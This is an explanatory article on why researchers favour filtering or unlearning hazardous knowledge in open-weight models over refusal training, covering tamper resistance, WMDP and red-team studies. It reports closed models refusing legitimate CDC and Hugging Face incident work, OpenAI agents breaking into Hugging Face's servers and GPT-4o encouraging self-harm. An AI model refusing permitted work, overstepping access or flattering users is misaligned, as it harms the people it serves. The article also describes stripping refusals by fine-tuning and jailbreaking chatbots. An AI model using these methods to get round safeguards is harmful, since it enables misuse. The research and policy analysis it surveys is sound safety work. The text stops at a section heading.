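# Why open-weight releases led researchers to remove hazardous knowledge instead of training models to refuse

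## Open weights, refusals and hazardous knowledge

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include the language models Llama 2 from Meta, R1 from DeepSeek and Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI. A closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers under its developer's control, and users reach it only through a service that the developer can monitor and block. Open weights let outside researchers study a model directly and let people adapt it for their own purposes, including harmful ones, without asking permission.

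Most developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Between 2023 and 2025, a number of researchers came to think that refusals cannot protect an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out. In their view, developers have to keep hazardous knowledge out of such a model during training or remove it before release. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, chiefly with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Some critics reply that removal is unnecessary as long as open models add little to what people can already do, and others reply that removal is not enough.

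### Where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and calculates which token is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers used in that calculation, and training sets their values. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. No single weight holds a given fact. What the model has learned about chemistry is spread across many of the same weights that produce its grammar, so a developer can't simply open the file of weights and delete a topic.

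Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the developer runs text through the model, often trillions of tokens, and adjusts the weights slightly each time to improve its predictions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier studies that models acquire most of their core knowledge in this stage. In post-training, the developer uses far smaller sets of examples and ratings to turn the text predictor into an assistant with a certain manner. This stage includes refusal training, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with polite refusals to make the model more likely to refuse.

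Refusal training changes a model's behaviour but leaves most of its knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that later training rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training can bring a hidden capability back.

### What a download leaves behind

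Refusals are only the first layer of protection for a closed-weight model. The developer also filters inputs and outputs, watches for patterns of misuse, bans accounts and fixes faults after launch. Nearly all of these measures depend on the model running on the developer's own machines.

| Safeguard | Closed-weight model | Open-weight model after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Users can try to talk their way around them | They come with the weights, and the user can train them away |
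| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers | Run only if the user installs them and leaves them on |
| Monitoring | The developer can search requests for signs of misuse | The developer has no view of private use |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer can cut a user off | A private copy needs no account |
| Later patches | One change can reach every user | Old copies keep working |

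Anthropic used several of these layers in a 2026 case. After finding that people had used Claude in ways that could help a biological weapons effort, the company banned and reported accounts and used the findings to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In the same article, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He argues that the safeguards "are gone" when a company lets you take the helper home instead of controlling your dealings with it.

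Refusals trained into a model remain when its weights are released. The French company Mistral claims that its trillion-parameter Large 4 refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three public tests, the highest rate among open models by its own count. Mistral also warns that the protections on its API (the interface through which other programs use its hosted model) do not carry over automatically when customers run the model themselves, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A developer can publish its filters alongside the weights, and Casper and colleagues think such tools are valuable, but users who don't want them can trivially disable them. An open-weight model's safety therefore depends almost entirely on the weights themselves.

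Researchers have also undone safeguards on closed-weight models, using paid services from some developers that let customers train a private version. But the developer still hosts the altered version and can inspect it or shut it down.

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot roll back or disable their copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have disabled the old copies. Developers who favour openness accept this point.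 *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines Lab, argues for releasing weights and describes release as irreversible. A licence can forbid misuse, but it cannot technically prevent it.

### Declining a topic and not knowing it

A harmless topic such as beekeeping can illustrate the difference between refusing to answer and lacking the knowledge. Suppose a developer pretrains one model on data that includes thousands of texts about beekeeping, then trains it to reply that it cannot discuss bees. A second model's training data contains nothing about beekeeping, and nobody has trained it to refuse anything. When asked how to keep a colony from swarming, the first model declines and the second gives a vague or invented answer. To an ordinary user, they may seem about equally useless.

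The two models respond differently to *fine-tuning*, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It works the same way as the earlier training, so anyone with the weights, some examples and enough computing power can do it. Getting the refusing model to answer takes only examples of a willing assistant. These need not mention beekeeping, because the model already has the knowledge. Researchers have repeatedly stripped refusals from real models in this way. The ignorant model would have to be taught beekeeping, which requires finding good texts on it first. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI presenting the paper by O'Brien and colleagues, argues that a model that doesn't know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be of help even if it never refuses.

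A developer can produce a model that lacks certain knowledge in two ways, both called *removal* here. *Data filtering* takes the unwanted material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. To filter out beekeeping, for example, a developer might list terms such as "apiary" and "brood frame", flag every document that contains at least two of them, and use a small classifier to separate the flagged documents that teach beekeeping from those that only mention it, such as a novel with a beekeeper in it. O'Brien and colleagues built this kind of two-stage filter for biology, and it added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The drawback is that a developer who thinks of a dangerous topic after pretraining has to train again from the beginning or use the other method.

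That route is *unlearning*, which changes a trained model so that it loses knowledge it has already acquired. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an early method, CUT, that works with two collections of text: a "forget" set on the unwanted topic and a "retain" set of ordinary prose. While a model processes text it produces intermediate numbers, its activations. CUT compares the activations that follow from telling the model it is a novice at a subject with those that follow from telling it that it is an expert. The difference gives a direction, and the method pushes the activations for the forget texts that way. At the same time it penalises any drift from the original activations on the retain texts. The quantity that training minimises is

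L = L_forget + α · L_retain,

where α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. The published version of the paper presents a method named RMU, which likewise works by controlling the model's internal representations.

Li and colleagues also tested CUT on harmless school subjects. After Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, unlearned physics, its accuracy on four-option physics questions fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy on related mathematics questions barely changed, from 34.6% to 33.5%. These results don't show whether the physics knowledge was removed or only became hard to reach, a difference that is important when anyone can download the model.

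*Tamper resistance* is how much effort it takes for someone who has the weights to undo a safeguard. Researchers usually measure that effort in training steps (one step is one adjustment of the weights) and in the amount of text an attacker needs. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, ran attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Resistance is always a matter of degree, because an attacker with enough good data and a large enough budget will eventually teach the model what was removed. EleutherAI therefore distinguishes resistance from robustness and does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. The hope is that tampering will take too much work for most people who would try it.

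### What WMDP measures

Researchers need a test of hazardous knowledge to find out whether removal has worked, but a public test that included the most dangerous details would itself be a hazard. To avoid this problem, they commonly use a benchmark called WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The published version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 multiple-choice questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, reports roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. According to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, each question has four options and the score is simple accuracy, so a model that guesses blindly will get about 25%.

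Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and experts from at least two organisations checked each one. Each question covers a precursor to the dangerous knowledge, a neighbouring topic, or one component of it. One sample question is which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growth in cell culture. The idea is that a model that has lost this surrounding expertise will have lost the dangerous knowledge too.

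There is some evidence that WMDP works as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. While writing the test, Li and colleagues took out 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private check. Two open-weight models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This doesn't show much about the ability to do harm, since the private questions are the same kind of exam questions as the public ones.

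Li and colleagues regard a low score on the test as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but they do not treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into the long sequence of steps that a weapon requires. A model can earn the same marks by memorising facts as by understanding them, and many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. The test does not examine whether a model would give a person useful help when they needed it, and it mostly leaves out reagents, equipment and laboratory skill.

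Models can also exploit shortcuts in WMDP's multiple-choice questions, picking the right letter without knowing the subject, so O'Brien and colleagues put together a more robust subset of the biology questions. WMDP scores are best read as evidence of what a model knows, and as rather weak evidence of what anyone could do with that knowledge.

### The releases that made the question pressing

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March somebody posted the files online, and copies spread beyond Meta's control. These were pretrained models without refusal training, so the leak showed more about the difficulty of recalling weights than about refusals.

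Llama 2 followed in July 2023, and this time Meta published the weights deliberately, for research and most commercial uses. The release included chat versions with extensive refusal training, so anyone could now test how long refusals last once the weights are public.

Mistral 7B, released in September 2023, was small enough to run on a good home computer, and Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of it. In early 2024, Li and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B correctly answered 65.5% of the biology questions in the first, slightly larger version of WMDP, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4, then among the strongest closed-weight models. Even allowing for the limits of multiple-choice tests, much of the knowledge that worried biosecurity experts was already in a file people could keep on a laptop.

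Larger releases narrowed the gap with the leading closed-weight models. Meta published a 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, which gave outside researchers a rare chance to do safety work on a model close to the frontier. OpenAI, which had not released the weights of any of its main language models since GPT-2 in 2019, released gpt-oss in August 2025.

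Kimi K3 is the largest of these models. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, unveiled it on 17 July 2026, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It scored close to leading American models on popular benchmarks but far behind them in an independent British test of cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Few individuals own hardware that can hold its 2.8 trillion parameters, but companies can host the model and rent out access. At first Moonshot offered K3 only through its own service, where it could still change or withdraw the model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reported that it published the weights on 27 July. From then on, Moonshot could not change or withdraw the copies that other people held.

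## The view that hazardous knowledge must be removed before release

The case for removal starts from the developer's loss of control over a downloaded model. Several researchers have made parts of it since 2022, and O'Brien and colleagues come closest to setting out the whole. As premises and a conclusion, it goes like this:

1. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can modify them.
2. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a dangerous request but leaves most of the relevant knowledge in the weights.
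3. Anyone who runs the model can switch off the filters that sit outside it.
4. Teaching a model hazardous knowledge that it lacks costs an attacker more than undoing a refusal.
5. Therefore, the safety of an open-weight model must rest on the hazardous knowledge that its weights don't contain.

The usual safeguards fail after release because attackers can modify the weights and remove the filters. This alone doesn't favour removing hazardous knowledge, since an attacker who can train a model to stop refusing can also train it on virology papers. The case for removal is that restoring the knowledge is harder than undoing a refusal. As in the beekeeping example, an attacker needs texts on the subject to teach it to a model, but not to stop the model refusing. People who want a chatbot's help because they lack expertise would struggle to tell sound texts from misleading ones.

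Refusal training gives way after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, while a method designed to withstand tampering lasts for hundreds, according to *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that filtering often takes significantly more computation to undo than safeguards added after pretraining, though the effort needed to remove those later safeguards varies and is not always clear.

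Attacks may also become easier. The forum post argues that a capable AI agent could do much of the engineering for a bad actor, in which case tamper resistance does little more than increase the effort an attack takes.

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering a promising layer of defence, but how much it protects depends on the attacker. In a strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026), an American policy research institute, says that a lone individual with few resources may fail if cut off from key materials and information, while a well-funded group or a state programme is harder to stop. The defensible conclusion is only that, of all the protections a developer can build into the weights, missing knowledge is probably the hardest to undo.

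### What the argument takes for granted

The argument also depends on the risk being material, meaning that a model with hazardous knowledge would make a mass-casualty attack noticeably more likely. If it wouldn't, a developer could accept all four premises and still see no reason to remove the knowledge, because removal has drawbacks and little benefit.

O'Brien and colleagues support this assumption with developers' 2025 warnings about their own closed-weight models. Google DeepMind wrote that a revision of Gemini might within months reach the company's critical level for helping novices do harm. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or make weapons. Open-weight models tend to trail closed-weight ones by six to twelve months, so the same abilities would soon be available for download. *The 2026 Singapore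 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at only several months.

These warnings were precautionary, and none shows that a model has helped anyone build a weapon. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory study in which novices worked with language models, and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 did better, so the assumption of material risk has become more plausible since O'Brien and colleagues wrote.

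The argument also depends on the model not regaining the removed knowledge while in use. An attacker might paste a scientific paper into the prompt or connect the model to a search engine, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information they were given. Removal therefore protects less when such documents are easier to find.

Finally, developers must be able to separate hazardous knowledge from useful knowledge. Otherwise, removing the hazardous knowledge also makes the model worse at medicine or computer security. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers can do this when the two are closely intertwined, as in offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. They also ask whether a model could work out hazardous knowledge from harmless texts that passed the filter.

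### Early versions of the argument

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Henderson, Mitchell, Manning and colleagues observed that open models make both useful and harmful systems cheaper to build. The main responses at the time were to restrict access or control exports. Henderson and colleagues wanted a technical alternative, which they called task blocking, that would let developers publish a model while making it hard to adapt to particular harmful tasks.

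Their method simulates an attacker during training. It repeatedly tries to adapt the model to a blocked task, then adjusts the weights so that such attempts make little progress, while preserving performance on a permitted task. In a test on a small language model, the method largely kept the model from identifying a person's gender (the blocked task) without harming its ability to identify the person's profession (the permitted task).

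This work had little to do with weapons, and it aimed to obstruct new learning rather than delete old knowledge. But it introduced the standard that later work kept. Henderson and colleagues judged a safeguard by how much harder it made misuse, and did not expect to make misuse of a public model impossible.

Gopal, Helm-Burger, Justen and colleagues (2023) organised a hackathon for their paper *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?* They told participants to find out how to obtain and release the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. Participants entered openly malicious prompts side by side into two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2: "Base", which still had its refusals, and "Spicy", which had been trained further to remove them.

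The Base version usually rejected the prompts, but Gopal and colleagues judged that the Spicy version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain the virus. They concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

The main objection to the study is that it had no control group using only the internet. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn raised it in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on the evidence linking open models to bioterrorism. Scientists had published the virus's genetic sequence and an account of its reconstruction by 2005, so participants might have learned as much from a search engine and a few papers. Without a control group, the study cannot show how much of the danger came from the model. In an earlier red-team exercise, in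 which people play attackers, RAND compared teams with and without language models and found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack.

The objection is a good argument against the claim that Llama 2 was dangerous. It is weaker against the comparison between the two versions, which suggests that the weights Meta published already contained much of the information the model refused to give. The hackathon could not show whether removing hazardous knowledge would help, because both versions had it. Taken literally, Gopal and colleagues' conclusion is an argument against releasing capable models at all. Removal appealed to people who agreed with them about the problem but still wanted open models.

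### From forgetting to never learning

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, proposed that a model should have only the knowledge it needs for its intended job in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, a forum post of December 2023. Cleverly worded prompts or a little fine-tuning could bring out abilities that developers had tried to suppress through safety training, and Casper took this as a sign that the abilities were still there.

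Casper described two approaches. A developer can identify particular unwanted abilities and remove them, or try to make the model forget everything it does not need for its intended use. "Deep" in the title means that the knowledge must stay gone even when someone attacks or retrains the model, which is a demanding standard. His argument applied to any model whose developer could not foresee every attack, in biology or any other field. This is always true of open-weight models, but it can be true of closed ones too.

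In 2024, Li and colleagues gave researchers a way to test the idea, with the WMDP questions and an unlearning method. They were mainly concerned with closed-weight models, whose users might extract hazardous knowledge with clever prompts or through a developer's fine-tuning service. They proposed that a company unlearn the knowledge before offering the model to the public, and keep the original for vetted researchers who need it. A developer that publishes weights cannot divide its users this way, since everyone gets the same file. An attacker with the weights can also retrain the model for as long as they like, which is a much harder test for unlearning than prompting.

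O'Brien and colleagues combined these strands in 2025 and moved the intervention to the start of training. They hypothesised that an attacker would find it much harder to elicit harmful behaviour from a model that had been unable to learn the unsafe knowledge during pretraining. In its account of the work, EleutherAI criticised the field for trying to use techniques developed for hosted models on open-weight ones. It said users can trivially bypass the resulting safeguards through fine-tuning, "even accidentally".

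EleutherAI asked why researchers had not properly tested an idea as simple as filtering before. Pretraining is expensive, so few academic or non-profit groups study it. Companies have the money, but competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Some developers reported filtering for safety without explaining their method, how much data they removed or precisely how much effect it had. O'Brien and colleagues trained otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data, so they could attribute differences between the models to the filter.

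By 2026, official and international bodies had adopted much of this argument. The AI Security Institute calls stringent filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open weights, and notes that developers have sometimes used it to justify releasing a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists resistance to harmful fine-tuning as a key goal when choosing training data. It also recommends that evaluators judge an open-weight model by the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, so a high refusal rate at release is not enough to show that the model is safe.

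### What happens to refusals after release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes two studies from 2023. Qi and colleagues found that a little further training, even on harmless data, weakened a model's refusals. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for under $200.

RAND studied the question again in 2026 with more capable models. A team led by Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who heads the institute's work on AI and biology, evaluated several open-weight models and then tampered with them. In an interview published by RAND, Guerra said the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing the safeguards was "actually pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could obtain such a model and remove its refusals.

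Guerra was more cautious about the consequences, saying that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. She also said that researchers find it very hard to test the risk from end to end. The RAND study is strong evidence that refusals are cheap to remove, but it does not show how much a model without them would help an attacker.

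Journalists have had similar results with less expertise. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story published by WXXI News, Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that this was once work for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory and now takes a laptop costing about $400.

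Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has a benchmark that scores models out of 100 for refusing requests that a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, and a version with its refusals removed scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on the answer. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the non-profit found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

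Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of making it. In May 2026, Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 6,000 that people had stripped of refusals with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024, WXXI News reported. In late September it hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards, according to Tech Against Terrorism. That count covers a wider range of models, so comparing it with the May figure doesn't show growth. The group also found that stripped versions of popular models appear less than three days after the originals. The creator of one widely used tool told the *Financial Times* that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times. That is his own count, and it doesn't show who the users were or what they wanted.

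Some people have good reasons for wanting a model stripped of its refusals. Schwartz mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher said that police could use a stripped model to simulate an attack. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that people should not equate removing refusals with harm, because refusals also block useful work.

The quickest and cheapest of these results come from models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3 is at least forty times larger, so altering it would presumably cost much more. Many hobbyists couldn't afford that, but a company or a well-funded group could, and only one would need to do it because others could then share the altered copy.

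### What refusals still protect

People who favour removal sometimes claim that refusals in open-weight models provide no protection. The cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News that the safeguards on such models are "effectively meaningless". *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post, argues that these safeguards offer "little to no defense".

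The view that hazardous knowledge must be removed before release goes too far, because an unmodified open-weight model will often refuse a dangerous request. On Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, open-weight models with their safeguards intact scored about as well as closed-weight ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many users lack both the skill and the incentive to remove safeguards, though it still identifies highly motivated attackers as a concern. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys provide rough evidence for this. They spent 293 days examining open models that people had left reachable over the internet, and among thousands of deployments they found hundreds whose operators had explicitly removed the safeguards, according to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), which carried a Reuters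 report. The companies could not see models running privately, where misuse would be easiest to hide.

Refusals in an open-weight model protect only against people who use the original and don't look for an altered version. Getting around them takes no technical skill, because anyone can download a copy that someone else has already altered. A business can also weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes the model on its own harmless data.

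This weaker claim is enough to support removal, because the argument is about people who set out to cause mass harm, and they are the most likely to look for a model with its refusals stripped out. But the argument is not a reason for developers to abandon refusals, since many harmful answers require no specialist knowledge. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a terrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told WXXI News that he worried most about stripped chatbots encouraging isolated people to carry out violent plans. Removing virology from a model's training data would not prevent this, because a model can encourage violence without knowing any virology.

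Refusals offer more protection in a hosted product, although determined users get around them there too. Cisco researchers bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, which relayed an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal*. But an attacker who has to keep rephrasing a request leaves a record on the developer's servers. After hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, OpenAI banned accounts involved in such exchanges. It also runs additional checks on sensitive biology questions, which may catch requests the model fails to refuse. A company that hosts an open-weight model for paying customers could use the same safeguards, but an attacker can avoid them by running the model elsewhere.

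A hosted model's refusals can also change after launch. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that most scores stayed flat between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to answering about 57%.

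Refusing legitimate requests makes defenders' work harder. Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, advanced closed-weight models wrongly classified Hugging Face's investigation as an attack and refused to help, so the company used Chinese open-weight models instead.

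## The view that open models can be released if they add little risk

Many researchers and companies doubt that hazardous knowledge in an open-weight model makes a serious attack much more likely. Would-be attackers already have search engines, textbooks, closed-weight models and older open-weight ones, and on this view a new model is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to them. Removing knowledge from a model that adds almost nothing would therefore do almost nothing to prevent attacks. This argument implies that developers can usually release a capable model without removing its hazardous knowledge. Few people who reason this way explicitly argue against filtering training data, however, and OpenAI, which produced some of their best evidence, filtered the data for its own model.

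### Risk compared with what

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a procedure for assessing *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology. The 25 researchers who wrote the paper included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who later co-authored O'Brien's work on filtering, and Peter Henderson, who had proposed task blocking, so the two sides of the debate overlap.

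The procedure comes from threat modelling, which computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. An analyst applies six steps to one kind of misuse at a time. Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full.

| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images of real people, made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who poses it | Hackers, small groups or states seek flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
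| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already exist |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software has spread widely |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, and documented harm to victims |
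| 5. Judge how easily society can defend against it | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Difficult, since many of the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay in use, however safe later ones are |

They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second, so the procedure doesn't automatically favour release. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete, including Gopal and colleagues' hackathon. They wrote that an incomplete study may still be right, but it cannot show by itself that open models have increased the risk to society.

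They pointed out, as 1a3orn had, that the information a model can give about dangerous pathogens is also on the internet. Besides RAND's red-team exercise, they cited another study that found models gave no significant advantage over internet access. They added that a lack of information might not be a major obstacle to an attack.

An estimate of added risk depends heavily on whether the analyst compares an open release with the world as it is or with the same model offered through a service its developer controls. Kapoor and colleagues wanted analysts to examine how well such a service's safeguards work instead of assuming that a closed model is safe. They also acknowledged that their procedure isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against benefits such as scientific research and competition, and it covers only dangers that somebody has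 already thought of.

The US government took a similar approach in July 2024. President Biden had asked the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, drew on 332 public comments. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) assessed marginal risks and found too little evidence to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its chapter *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. The agency was deciding what the government should forbid, not what a careful developer should leave out of its training data.

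### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two of the researchers behind the framework, went further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether a model's output is harmful usually depends on circumstances the model has no information about. A phishing email is an ordinary email with a malicious link or attachment. The model that writes the email has no access to what the link or attachment contains, so the only way to make it refuse phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. They think defences belong where attackers use a model's output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

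They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. Like Guerra, they think the hard parts come after an attacker has found the information, when most of the attacker's questions would concern ordinary synthetic biology. To ensure that a model didn't help, a developer would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. If that is right, a developer who removed knowledge instead would have to remove ordinary biology as well to get the same assurance.

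The argument is stronger against refusals than against removal. A model has to judge users' intentions to refuse only the dangerous requests, whereas removal requires no such judgment because it withholds the knowledge from everyone. That is reasonable when few legitimate users need the knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar tradeoff elsewhere, saying it is worthwhile for developers to block all nude images even though the model cannot tell which ones lack consent. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either is unhelpful.

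Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that monitoring could give closed-weight models a notable advantage, because reviewing an account's hundreds of requests together is far easier than judging each one as it arrives. They also acknowledge that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society, which has to build and maintain them.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure how much risk releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss would add. Developers had usually estimated the dangers of an open-weight model by checking how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this tests the version the developer releases, while a determined attacker would use an altered one. So before the release, they altered gpt-oss to make it as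 capable of harm as they could and tested the result, a method they called malicious fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's best training methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained it to excel in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a worrying level of ability in that area.

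The comparison model was o3, a closed-weight OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

The further training improved the biology scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. It did well on written questions but was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's own tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, the two models were about equal on average. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open-weight models tested, though often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored roughly three to five points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could search the web. On most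 of OpenAI's tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss as released.

In cybersecurity the training made little difference. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, within the margin of error, and never beat o3. Neither model completed any simulated network attack without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which specialist training did not fix. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss only with o3 in this field, so the study doesn't show how much hacking ability it added beyond that of other open-weight models.

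They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was openly available but would not substantially advance it, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of the study's choices made gpt-oss look riskier. For example, the researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models. Other choices could have made gpt-oss look safer. The training sets were fairly small, the software around the model was simple, and most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the skills an attacker would need.

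Using o3 as a benchmark also has a weakness. Wallace and colleagues tested a version that doesn't refuse biology requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI can monitor and ban o3's users, so an open-weight model with the same abilities would still add some risk.

OpenAI also removed some hazardous knowledge from gpt-oss. It reused filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful material from the pretraining data, especially on biosecurity, and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. To test the effect of the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed-weight model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they trained the refusals out of both, the two models performed about equally well in biology, so cutting the data had not produced an easy gain in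 safety.

This is fairly weak evidence against filtering in general. Halving a dataset still leaves a lot to learn from, and o4-mini differed from gpt-oss in other ways, whereas O'Brien and colleagues compared models that were identical apart from the filter. Wallace and colleagues suggest the result could even be reassuring, because an attacker who trained gpt-oss on more biology might not gain much quickly. But they did not try training the model on the documents that had been filtered out, a step they say might have made their altered model more dangerous.

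### Whether AI help carries over to the laboratory

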